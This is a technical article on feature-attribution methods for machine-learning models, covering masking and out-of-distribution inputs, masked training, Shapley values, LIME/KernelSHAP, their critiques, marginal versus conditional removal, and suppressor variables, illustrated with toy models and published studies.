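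They measure this lean by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on complete inputs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the frequencies match. If a model labels half of the complete scans "tumor" but only a tenth of the masked ones, the divergence is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. But the divergence can be 0 even when many individual predictions change, as long as the changes balance out. It can also be high when the model is responding sensibly, since "healthy" may be a reasonable answer when the mask hides the tumor.

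Marking a value explicitly as missing doesn't guarantee better behaviour. XGBoost, a popular type of model for tabular data, accepts missing values directly, but Sridhar and colleagues found that this option could make the lean worse on two medical datasets. Presumably it helps only if the model learned how to handle missing values from its training data. Sridhar and colleagues also note that someone who wants to conceal a model's use of race or gender can build it to behave differently on altered inputs than on real ones.

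### A healthy version of the same patient

To avoid strange inputs, Geiger and colleagues argue that a medical reference should look like a plausible scan, contain no evidence of the disease and stay close to the patient's own scan. They make one with a generative model that turns the diseased scan into a healthy variant. The question is then how the patient's scan differs from the one they might have had without the disease.

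They tested the idea with Integrated Gradients on oesophageal pressure recordings, chest X-rays and brain scans in which the diseased region was marked. The table gives the share of the total attribution that fell outside this region, so lower is better by their standard. For the healthy variant, it gives the result from the better of two generators on each dataset.

| Data | Zeros | Blur | Healthy variant |
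|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure recordings | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Brain scans | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The improvement is consistent, but most of the attribution still falls outside the marked region. Some of the gain follows from the design, because Integrated Gradients gives no score to a pixel that is the same in the input and the reference. A reference that alters only the diseased tissue therefore leaves the rest of the map blank whatever the network does. This can't explain all of the gain, because subtracting the healthy variant from the scan gave far worse maps, with 87% to 97% of the total outside the region.

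A more serious doubt is whether the marked regions are the right standard. They record where the disease is, but the classifier may use something else, such as a watermark. Geiger and colleagues built a map that scored only pixels inside the marked region, then removed pixels in the order it gave. The classifier's confidence didn't fall especially fast. They couldn't tell whether the classifier was using other parts of the image or reacting to the altered pixels. Their results therefore show that the maps agree better with medical knowledge, but not whether they agree better with the classifier.

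### Training on inputs with gaps

If altered inputs are a problem because they are unfamiliar to the model, one remedy is to train the model on them. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches blacked out. The retrained network changed its predictions much less when patches were removed, and LIME's rankings now did better than random ones.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, developed this approach for text classifiers. They started from RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in hidden words, which already has a token that means "something is hidden here". RoBERTa's original training hides only about 15% of each text, and ordinary fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task, can undo what it learned about that token. When they fine-tune the model, they leave half of each batch complete.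 For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and hide that share of the tokens. Hase and colleagues had earlier trained models to support a fixed number of masked tokens, and Vafa and colleagues had used a similar idea in models that predict the next word.

When every word is masked, a sensible classifier should do no worse than one that always picks the most common class. The models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse, so they must have been reacting to the masks themselves. The models with masked fine-tuning reached the expected level and lost no accuracy on complete texts across 16 datasets, but they needed roughly twice as many passes through the training data. On two artificial question-answering datasets, the larger version of RoBERTa failed to train stably in up to three of five runs.

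Madsen, Reddy and Chandar also report that scores based on masking were consistently more faithful than scores based on gradients. Their test masks the top-ranked tokens and measures how far performance falls, so it favours scores based on masking. They don't compare the result with ordinary fine-tuning, because the test wouldn't be valid if masked inputs were out of distribution for the model.

Replacing a word with a mask the model is familiar with shows how much the word adds to what the other words already imply. This is because a model that has to classify texts with gaps does best if it considers everything the gaps could contain, given the remaining words. In a review that gives a film "two thumbs up", the word "thumbs" is so easy to guess that masking it should hardly change the prediction, even if the model uses the word whenever it is there. Finding out what would happen if the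 reviewer had written a different word requires substituting that word.

### Steerling-8B and its two conditions

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs extended masked training to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from raw text. Their Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model with eight billion parameters. Throughout training, it learns to restore tokens that have been replaced by masks, with the share of masked tokens varying widely, and it generates text by filling in blocks of masks. Most language models learn only to predict the next token, so they get no comparable training on missing tokens.

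The team sets two conditions for calling an attribution faithful:

- Agreement: the scores predict how much an intervention, such as masking a token, will change the output, to within a stated tolerance.
- Validity: training covered the altered states that the intervention produces.

Both conditions apply to a stated family of interventions, so a set of scores can meet the agreement condition for single removals and fail it for joint ones. On model A, the removal scores of (0,0) predict every single removal exactly. Their sum predicts no change when both features are removed, but the output falls by 1. On model B, the same calculation predicts a fall of 2, but the output again falls by only 1.

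The conditions also distinguish failures of validity from failures of agreement, which are easy to confuse. Blacking out one patch of an image for ResNet-50 gives a score that agrees perfectly with the effect of blacking out that patch, because the score is that effect. The score still fails on validity because the blacked-out image is an unfamiliar input. A gradient involves no unfamiliar input, but it can fail on agreement when someone uses it to predict the effect of a large change.

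Training a model on masked inputs helps make masking a valid way to remove a token, but it doesn't guarantee that a computed attribution will match the effect of masking. Guide Labs defines a token's score as the fall in a logit when a mask replaces the token, but computes it with Integrated Gradients, moving from the mask's embedding to the token's. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. If only one token moves while the others stay in place, adding up the slopes along the path gives the effect of masking that token, apart from numerical error. If all tokens move together, as in the usual form of Integrated Gradients, the result may differ from that effect. For the model x1·x2, with both features equal to 1 and a baseline of 0, the usual form gives each feature a score of one half, while removing either one lowers the output by 1. The published formula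 gives the path of a single token but doesn't specify whether the others move too.

Madsen and colleagues state that the path runs through states on which the model was trained, but this is true only of its two ends. The points between them blend a mask with a word, and in training of the kind the paper describes, the model is given only one or the other. The four interpretability measures tracked as the model grows all concern its internal concepts, so they don't resolve either doubt about the scores for input tokens.

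### What it costs, and which model it explains

Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This suggests that a model with a trained form of absence can be useful, but it doesn't show how much training for absence itself affects performance. The team's main experiments on performance loss compare models with and without a separate module for concepts, using the same training objective within each pair. The module reduces performance slightly, but these experiments don't show how predicting the next token instead would change it.

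Too much masking may harm a model. During pretraining, the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, peaked around the midpoint and then fell by about a quarter. The team attributes the decline to a schedule that masked more and more of the text as training went on. A gentler schedule might avoid it.

None of this explains a model already trained in the ordinary way. Jain and colleagues warn that what holds for a network retrained on masked images may not hold for the original. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar avoid the problem by explaining and deploying the same mask-trained model. That works for someone about to build a classifier, but it doesn't help a patient or a regulator who wants to know why an existing one reached its decision.

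Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes less computation than retraining and leaves the network unchanged. They multiply its logits by a matrix and add a constant to each, using a different matrix and constants for each fraction of missing features. On eight medical datasets of images, exam questions and tables, this often reduced the bias towards certain classes more than retraining did. But they fit the correction so that a masked input receives the label the network gave the complete input, even when 15 of 16 patches are missing. If the tumour is in a missing patch, "healthy" may be the best answer for the remaining patches, but the correction pushes the prediction away from it. And although the correction can offset a general bias towards "healthy", it can't recover evidence that the network missed because of the black patches.

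## How should credit be shared among features that act together?

In model A, min(1, x1 + x2), removing one feature at a time gives each feature a score of 0, although together they produce the whole output. The usual remedy is the Shapley value, which accounts for every possible group of features.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A feature is necessary to the extent that the output falls when we remove it and keep the rest. It is sufficient to the extent that it restores the output when we keep it and remove the rest. These are the two kinds of score that the toy models received earlier, for removing one feature from the complete input and for adding one to an empty input:

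| Model | Necessity of x1 | Necessity of x2 | Sufficiency of x1 | Sufficiency of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: min(1, x1 + x2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B: x1·x2² | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The relevant column depends on what the user wants to do. A spammer whose message contains two suspicious words wants to know whether deleting one of them will get the message past the filter, which depends on whether that word is necessary for the block. Someone writing an ordinary newsletter wants to know whether a single word is sufficient to get it blocked.

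Many cases are mixed. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton. A species of beetle grows long wings if it lives at certain temperatures and has at least one of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, the temperature is necessary, but neither mutation is. None of the three is sufficient alone. Both mutations therefore get 0 in both columns, although the beetle would have had short wings with neither mutation.

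### The Shapley value

Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present and some replacement stands in for the others. The choice of replacement matters so much that Sarpong and Commey cite a catalogue of four different "Shapley values" for models. Once v is settled, the Shapley value of feature i among n features is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

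where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in output when i joins S. The fraction in the first is the share of all n! orderings in which the members of S come first and i comes next. So the formula credits each feature with the change it causes on joining, averaged over all orders of adding the features one at a time.

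With two features there are only two orders:

| Order | Model A: credit to x1, x2 | Model B: credit to x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| x2, then x1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

In model A the feature added first gets all the credit, and in model B the feature added last does. Averaging over the orders gives (1/2, 1/2) in both models, so a reader can't tell from the scores whether removing one feature would leave the output unchanged or eliminate it entirely.

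For two features, the Shapley value is the mean of necessity and sufficiency. For n features, those two comparisons get a weight of 1/n each, and the rest of the weight goes to groups of intermediate size. The beetle's mutations get all their credit from those intermediate groups. The temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6, because a mutation makes the difference only when it is added after the temperature and before the other mutation.

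The Shapley value owes much of its appeal to a theorem. It is the only rule that meets all of these conditions:

- Completeness: the scores sum to the output with all features minus the output with none.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every group get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that makes no difference to any group gets 0.
- Additivity: if a model is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two.

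### LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME fits a linear function b0 + b1·z1 + … + bn·zn to the model's outputs on randomly masked copies of the input, where z_i is 1 if the copy keeps feature i and 0 if not. The fit minimises the squared error, with more weight on copies close to the original, plus a penalty if the function uses too many features. The coefficient b_i is feature i's score.

LIME's scores depend on how the copies are weighted. Suppose that, for the toy models, the complete input has a weight of 4, each copy with one feature missing has a weight of 2, and the empty copy has a weight of 1. Without a penalty, LIME then gives (1/3, 1/3) for model A and (2/3, 2/3) for model B. The scores differ because giving more weight to copies near the original puts more emphasis on necessity, which is 0 in A and 1 in B. With equal weights, every feature in both models would score one half. The user or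 a software default sets the weights, and the scores need not sum to any particular value. Here they sum to 2/3 for A and 4/3 for B, although both models output 1 for the complete input.

Lundberg and Lee found the weights that turn LIME's coefficients into Shapley values, and called the resulting method KernelSHAP. A copy that keeps k of the n features gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ],

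where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. With four features, copies that keep one or three of them get a weight of 1/4, and copies that keep two get 1/8. For the complete and the empty copy the denominator is 0, so the weight is infinite, which forces the linear function to match the model exactly at both. On the toy models this gives one half to each feature, as it should.

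An exact answer needs all 2ⁿ copies, more than a million for 20 features, so in practice the software uses a sample. Sampling adds errors, but the objections below apply to exact Shapley values too.

### Do the axioms suit explanations?

Kumar and colleagues accept the theorem but doubt that its conditions are the right ones for explaining a model. They focus on additivity, which a textbook on game theory calls "not nearly so innocent as the other two" (symmetry and dummy). Without additivity, a rule could give 0 to every dummy and divide the total equally among the remaining features. For the model 3·x1 + x2 at (1,1), with a reference of 0, that rule gives (2,2), while the Shapley value gives (3,1), which is plainly better.

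Most interesting models aren't sums. Kumar and colleagues consider a product of independent features that each average 0. If random draws replace the missing features, the average output is 0 unless every feature is present, so all the features get the same score. At (10, 0.1), a two-feature product outputs 1 and each feature gets one half. But adding 1 to the first feature raises the output to only 1.1, while adding 1 to the second raises it to 11. The Shapley value is therefore no more useful for finding the change with the largest effect than the equal split was for the sum. The scores still correctly describe removal, since the average output drops to 0 whichever feature is missing.

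Another objection is that the scores may not make the comparison people want. When random draws stand in for missing features, the scores divide the gap between this output and the average output. People who ask for an explanation usually have a more specific contrast in mind, and there may be no real case whose output equals the average. The Shapley value also averages over every group of features, including groups that nobody asked about. In the beetle example, Lipton thinks temperature better explains the long wings, because each mutation was dispensable. Dividing the credit three ways fits poorly with this view, although the Shapley value does rank temperature first.

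A positive score does not mean that increasing the feature would increase the output. Kumar and colleagues give the example of the model 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0, so a person with x = 1 has an output of 2 and a score of 2. Raising x would lower the output, because 2 is the maximum, but that person might take the positive score as a reason to raise it. Such misreadings seem to be common. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output and used it anyway to decide whether a model was ready to deploy.

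### Irrelevant features with high scores

Marques-Silva and Huang, who work on explanations with logical guarantees, make a more radical criticism. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), they argue that the use of Shapley values in explanation is "fundamentally flawed", because a feature with no bearing on a prediction can rank above features that determine it.

The revised version of their paper, *Explainability is Not a Game* (2024), gives the example of a small college that predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The model is a decision tree with three features: honours status, urban or non-urban home, and field of study (humanities, arts or sciences). It predicts 1 activity for every honours student. Among other students, it predicts 7 for arts students from urban homes, 4 for arts students from non-urban homes, and 0 for those studying humanities or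 sciences.

The tree predicts 1 for an honours student from an urban home who studies science, and her honours status guarantees that prediction. Yet if all combinations of features are equally likely, the Shapley value of honours status is exactly 0. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) gives values of 0.083 for her urban home and −0.5 for her field. If the tree predicted 2 and 3 instead of 4 and 7 for arts students without honours, honours status would have the highest score, 0.278, even though no honours student's prediction would change.

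The zero results from a cancellation, like the one in the lung-cancer trials. If we know nothing else about the student, learning that she has honours lowers the expected prediction from 1.42, the average over all students, to 1, because it rules out the 4 and the 7. If we already know that she studies science, it raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 1. Weighted over all the groups, the falls and rises are equal in size.

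Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, reduce the problem to two features that are each 0 or 1. Their model outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it outputs 1 − 6α if x2 = 0 and 1 + 2α if x2 = 1, where α can be any number except 0. At (1,1), fixing x1 raises the average output by α if x2 is still unknown and lowers it by α if x2 is known, so x1 scores their average, 0. x2 scores α, which could be 100, even though changing x2 at this input would not change the output.

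### What counts as relevant

These examples depend on how Marques-Silva and Huang define relevance. They look for sets of features whose actual values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A set is minimal if removing any member breaks this guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise. For the science student, the only minimal set contains just honours status.

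This definition is sensible for someone who asks why the model predicted 1 and not some other number. The Shapley value instead divides up the gap between 1 and the average of 1.42. Arts students without honours raise the average above 1, and she isn't one of them partly because she studies science. A large negative score for science is therefore a reasonable answer to the question of why her prediction is below average, though few users of the software know they are asking that.

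Defenders of the Shapley value can correctly reply that it was never guaranteed to give irrelevant features a score of 0. The dummy condition covers only a feature that makes no difference to any group, and field of study makes a large difference to students without honours. But advocates have been less careful in print. In an influential 2010 paper quoted by Marques-Silva and Huang, Štrumbelj and Kononenko say the condition guarantees 0 for any feature without influence "on the prediction".

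The 2023 paper also has an example without large numbers, which addresses another possible objection, that the college example is rigged because its 4 and 7 can pull an average anywhere. The classifier in this example, given as a truth table, has four binary features. It outputs 1 if x1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and 0 otherwise. At (0,0,0,0) the output is 0, and x1 is irrelevant because the zeros of x2, x3 and x4 guarantee that output. Yet x1 scores 0.172, which is larger in magnitude than the −0.120 that each of the others scores.

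Setting x1 to 0 doubles the average output, from 3/16 to 3/8, so its positive score marks it as evidence for an output of 1, which the model didn't give. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because x1 plays no part in either fixing the prediction or changing it, and they are right about this input. Still, a reader who keeps the signs would not think x1 explains the output of 0, while one who ranks features by absolute score, as many charts do, would put x1 at the top.

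Marques-Silva and Huang measured how often this happens by checking all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 inputs. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature outranked all the others for at least one input. Their totals also show that, across all pairs of a function and an input, the milder problem occurred in about 10% and the more serious one in about 0.16%.

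Most of these functions look nothing like a trained model. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings exist for any number of binary features, but not how common they are in practice. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to the objection that the counterexamples should come from complex, practical classifiers by arguing that computing exact Shapley values for those classifiers is unrealistic. The 2024 article reports that some of the problems do occur in practical decision trees and decision graphs.

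### Changing what the scores divide

By 2026 Marques-Silva no longer blamed the Shapley value itself. He holds that the theory is sound and that the fault lies in v, the function whose value the features share. He describes two replacements for the average output. One is the probability that the prediction stays the same when the missing features vary at random. The other is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. Applied to the two classifiers above, they give:

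| v(S) | Student: honours, home, field | Binary classifier: x1, then each of x2, x3, x4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | 0, 0.083, −0.5 | 0.172, −0.120 |
| Probability of the same prediction | 0.5, 0, 0 | −0.172, 0.120 |
| Guarantee of the prediction | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1/3 |

Using the probability fixes the college example because it treats all predictions other than 1 the same, whether they are 2 or 7. It can't fix the binary classifier, where it only reverses the signs. Using the guarantee fixes both and always gives irrelevant features a score of 0. The guarantee resembles a 1954 measure of voting power that credits a voter for turning a losing coalition into a winning one.

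The guarantee has drawbacks too. Its scores are never negative, so they can't show evidence against a prediction, and they ignore the size of a change except through a threshold for what counts as the same output. If only the complete input guarantees the prediction, as may often be true of a large network, every feature gets the same score of 1/n. The guarantee also doesn't recover the difference between the toy models that was lost with the Shapley value. If their features can only be 0 or 1, the guarantee takes the same values as the outputs at the corners, so both models get (1/2, 1/2) again.

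Checking a guarantee over all possible inputs is usually too slow. Marques-Silva and colleagues check it over a sample instead, and treat a set of features as sufficient if every example in the sample that shares its values also has the same prediction. They acknowledge that the results are accurate for the data but not necessarily for the model. A small sample may not include an example that would break the guarantee.

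### How the rankings fare on real data

In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) tested whether the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest are necessary or sufficient for a prediction. They randomly chose 200 test cases from each of three datasets about income and credit. They then used DiCE and a method from Wachter and colleagues to search for altered versions of each case that would receive a different prediction.

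Mothilal and colleagues measured necessity by letting the programs change only one of the three top-ranked features and recording how often the programs succeeded. They measured sufficiency by letting the programs change everything except that feature. If the programs still succeeded as often as before, the feature was not sufficient.

On German-Credit, which has 20 features, no top-ranked feature had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three could alter the prediction almost every time. Sufficiency was close to 0 on German-Credit and on Adult-Income, which has eight features. The third dataset, LendingClub, has a dominant feature, a loan grade that the lender assigns. LIME ranked it first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. Changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to produce one altered case with a different prediction, but that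 feature's sufficiency was below 20% in the tests with DiCE.

These tests are harsh, partly because they compared the 17 features outside the top three on German-Credit, as a group, with single features. The tests also use a search program that looks for the most damaging values it can find, whereas SHAP averages over typical ones. Fixing one feature is unlikely to preserve a prediction when the 19 others can be altered. The order of the features did better than their absolute importance, since higher-ranked features were generally more necessary. The exception was LIME's second feature on Adult-Income, usually education.

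Mothilal and colleagues interpret LIME and SHAP as measures of sufficiency, which complement the necessity measured by counterfactual examples, but the formulas don't support this very well. The Shapley value gives necessity and sufficiency equal weight, and LIME gives necessity more weight if it favours copies near the original. The practical advice to compare several methods is still sound. On a hospital dataset with more than 200 features, LIME's most important features concerned the patient's chief complaint, SHAP's were demographic, and DiCE's came from triage. Analysts who each saw only one of these lists could reach very different views of the model.

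### Interaction scores

One way to keep what the Shapley value averages away is to score pairs of features as well as single ones. For two features, the interaction is

v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅),

where ∅ is the empty set. It measures how far the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. For model A it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and for model B it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. A negative interaction means that the features partly duplicate each other, and a positive one means that they achieve more together than apart.

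Each feature's Shapley value is its separate effect plus half of the interaction. This gives 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 in model A and 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 in model B. The Shapley values are the same in both models, but reporting the separate effects and the interaction distinguishes them.

With more than two features, the effect of a pair can depend on which others are present, so one has to average again or add terms for larger groups. In the beetle example, temperature has an interaction of 1 with each mutation when the other is absent, and a three-way term of −1 accounts for a second mutation adding nothing. Twenty features have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and few readers will study a list that long to understand one prediction.

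## Which feature gets the credit when features are correlated?

There are two common ways to randomly draw values for the missing features in a Shapley value. Marginal removal, often called "interventional", draws them from the data without regard to the remaining features, while conditional removal, often called "observational", draws only values that fit with the remaining features. The two methods give the same scores when features are independent, but can give very different scores when features are correlated.

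Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, illustrate the difference with a model that returns x1 and ignores x2. In the data, x1 is a fair coin that comes up 0 or 1, and x2 is always an exact copy of it. At the input (1,1), the average outputs are:

| Features present | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
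| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only when x2 is present and x1 is missing. In that case, marginal removal draws x1 from the whole dataset, where half of the values are 0. Conditional removal draws x1 only from cases where x2 is 1, and x1 is also 1 in all of them.

Under marginal removal, adding x1 raises the output by 1/2 whether or not x2 is already there, and adding x2 never changes it, so the Shapley values are (1/2, 0). Under conditional removal, whichever feature comes first raises the output by 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of (1/4, 1/4).

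The marginal scores measure how the output would change if someone typed a new value into one of the program's input fields and left the other field alone. Typing a new x2 doesn't change the output. The conditional scores measure how much a person who can't see the input would learn about the output from being told one of the features, and being told x2 is enough to know the output exactly.

The model ignores x2, but x2's score of 1/4 doesn't violate the dummy condition, because x2 changes the averages in the table under conditional removal.

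### The case for marginal removal

Janzing and colleagues argue that an attribution should describe what causes the output. They distinguish the real features of a person or object from the program's inputs. The real features may influence each other in unknown ways, but the inputs are the only causes of the program's output. Setting one input doesn't affect the others, which should therefore keep their usual distribution. In Judea Pearl's causal notation, the marginal average is E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], where "do" means that someone has set the features in S instead of observing them.

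Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but approximated them with marginal averages, which are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal average is the right quantity to use. If they are right, researchers who tried to bring SHAP closer to the conditional average were making it worse.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, goes further and calls the conditional approach "fundamentally unsound". Rozenfeld uses a causal version of the Shapley value, which always adds causes before their effects. In the copied-feature example, this version gives (1/2, 0) if x1 causes x2 and (0, 1/2) if x2 causes x1. The conditional scores of (1/4, 1/4) are the average of these two, so Rozenfeld concludes that conditional removal treats a mere correlation as a causal link in each direction.

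This conclusion is too strong. An ordinary Shapley value averages over both orders by definition, so the match doesn't show that conditional scores depend on any causal assumption. A person who learns that x2 is 1 can infer that the output is 1 whether or not either feature causes the other. The objection is fair against anyone who reads the score of x2 as the effect of changing x2.

### The case for conditional removal

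Marginal removal evaluates the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur. In a dataset of ages and driving licences, for example, it can pair one person's age with another person's licence status and create a licence holder too young to drive. In the copied-feature example, half of the inputs created when one feature is missing are impossible, because the two features have different values.

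Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that treating correlated features as independent "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model. But they measure accuracy against the conditional Shapley value, so their warning won't persuade anyone who rejects that definition.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, raise an objection that doesn't depend on this standard. Two models can agree on every input that ever occurs and still get different marginal scores. These four models all return 1 at (1,1) and 0 at (0,0), the only inputs in the copied-feature data:

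| Model | Marginal scores at (1,1) | Conditional scores at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| x2 | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| 100·x1 − 99·x2 | 50, −49.5 | 1/4, 1/4 |

The marginal scores differ only because the models would behave differently at (0,1) and (1,0). A developer can exploit this to hide a model's use of a sensitive feature. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions on 98.5% of the data, but the average marginal score for sex over the dataset fell to zero. The two networks had similar conditional scores.

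The zero is accurate in that the new network hardly responds to the sex column. But an auditor usually wants to know whether predictions still follow sex through other columns, and on that question the zero is falsely reassuring.

In another experiment, Frye and colleagues created data with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden 0 or 1. In 1% of cases, which were the outliers, the first five features showed the opposite value from the rest. A model learned to detect the outliers with perfect accuracy, so a good explanation should give those five features the highest scores. Marginal removal failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. It failed because mixing values from different cases created new outliers, which the detector flagged. Conditional removal made far fewer errors.

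Outlier detection is an especially hard case for marginal removal because the model is designed to detect unusual combinations of feature values, which marginal removal can create. A model that adds up its features would be much less affected.

### What conditional removal costs

Conditional scores depend on which features one chooses to explain, and these can include features the model never receives. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index, which the model did not use, to the features being explained, it received credit because it is correlated with the other features, whose scores became relatively smaller.

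Kumar and colleagues show that adding a redundant feature can change the balance between the original ones. Suppose a model multiplies two independent coins, A and B, which both show 1. The output exceeds its average by 3/4, and each coin gets a score of 3/8. If we add C, an exact copy of B that the model ignores, the conditional scores become 5/12 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. A now scores higher than B, and higher than B and C combined, although the model and its predictions haven't changed. If B is a sensitive feature, a fairness audit's result could depend on whether the auditor included its copy.

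Conditional averages are also harder to estimate than marginal averages, which need only the original model and a sample of rows. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a person who is 5.879 feet tall. Few people in any dataset have exactly that height, and even fewer also match on the other features. Researchers therefore usually train a second model to fill in the missing features or to predict the average output. That model's errors affect the scores and are hard to measure, because nobody knows the true averages for real data.

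### Explaining the model or the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice depends on whether one wants to be "true to the model" or "true to the data", and they support this with an example of each.

The first example uses loan applications and a linear model that predicts the log odds of default. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features by their Shapley values and set them to their averages one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was guaranteed, because a feature's marginal score in a linear model is its coefficient times its distance from the average, and setting the feature to its average changes the output by exactly that amount. The test illustrates what marginal scores mean, but it isn't independent evidence that they are better. It also changes one input at a time, which a real applicant may not be able to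 do.

The other example is about finding genes that determine how a cancer responds to a drug. Chen, Janizek and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to use one feature from a correlated group and leave out the others. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they also credited genes that the Lasso had left out in favour of a correlated gene.

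Spreading credit helps here because researchers can test several candidate genes in the laboratory. It doesn't identify which of them matters. In the copied-feature example, both features would get the same score even if only one affected the outcome. Chen, Janizek and colleagues also found that by replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a linear model that tends to keep correlated features together, they could get marginal scores to spread the credit. Someone interested in the data can therefore change the model instead of the kind of removal.

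Frye and colleagues give further evidence that conditional scores describe the data. If a model has learned the true probabilities, its conditional average for a set of features is the probability of the label given those features. They trained a model to predict whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs, then trained 1,024 more, one for each subset of the ten. The original model's conditional scores closely matched the average gain in accuracy from adding each drug to the retrained models. This match depends on the original model being good. For a poor model, the conditional scores describe how the features relate to its mistaken predictions.

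### Adding causal knowledge

Some researchers avoid the choice by using knowledge about how the features cause each other. Kumar and colleagues describe one such method, asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over certain orders, such as those in which causes join before effects. This is the rule that gave (1/2, 0) or (0, 1/2) for the copied feature. It deliberately drops the symmetry condition. It also works with partial causal knowledge, because one can restrict the order of some features and leave the rest free.

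*Causal Shapley Values* (2020), by Heskes and colleagues, also counts a feature's indirect effects. If a person's age affects their income and the model uses only income, age can still receive credit. Shapley Flow credits the links between features instead of the features themselves. All of these require at least part of a causal graph, a diagram of which features cause which. Chen, Covert and colleagues recommend marginal and conditional removal for most purposes because the graph is rarely known.

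### Suppressor variables

Unlike the disputed features discussed so far, a suppressor variable carries no information about the label being predicted, but a good model uses it to remove noise from another feature. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple example. Let s be the signal we want to recover and d an unrelated disturbance. One sensor measures x1 = s + d, and another measures only the disturbance, x2 = d. The best model is x1 − x2, which equals s.

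Suppose s and d are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. If s is 1 and d is 2, the input is (3,2) and the output is 1. The scores are:

| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley value, marginal removal | 3 | −2 |
| Shapley value, conditional removal | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

Conditional removal takes the correlation into account but doesn't solve the problem. Knowing x2 alone gives no information about s, so the expected output stays at 0. Knowing x1 alone raises the expected output to 1.5, because on average half of x1 is signal. Adding x2 then lowers it to 1, and x2's score is half of that change, or −0.25.

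*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for many methods on a similar problem. The gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients, permutation tests and both kinds of SHAP all give the suppressor a non-zero score. The suppressor can outrank the informative feature. For example, if the disturbance were twice as strong in x1, the best model would be x1 − 2·x2. A few methods give the suppressor a score of 0, including one based on the covariance between each feature and the output.

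Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that scoring suppressors as important defeats most of the purposes for which people use attributions. They propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property: a feature should get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the label. Without this property, they argue, several common inferences fail:

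- A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. If normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model uses age to adjust for that. A doctor who sees a high score for age may wrongly reject the model or take age for a risk factor.
- A hiring model may give weight to sex in order to remove its influence on another feature, so that the output depends on sex less than it otherwise would.
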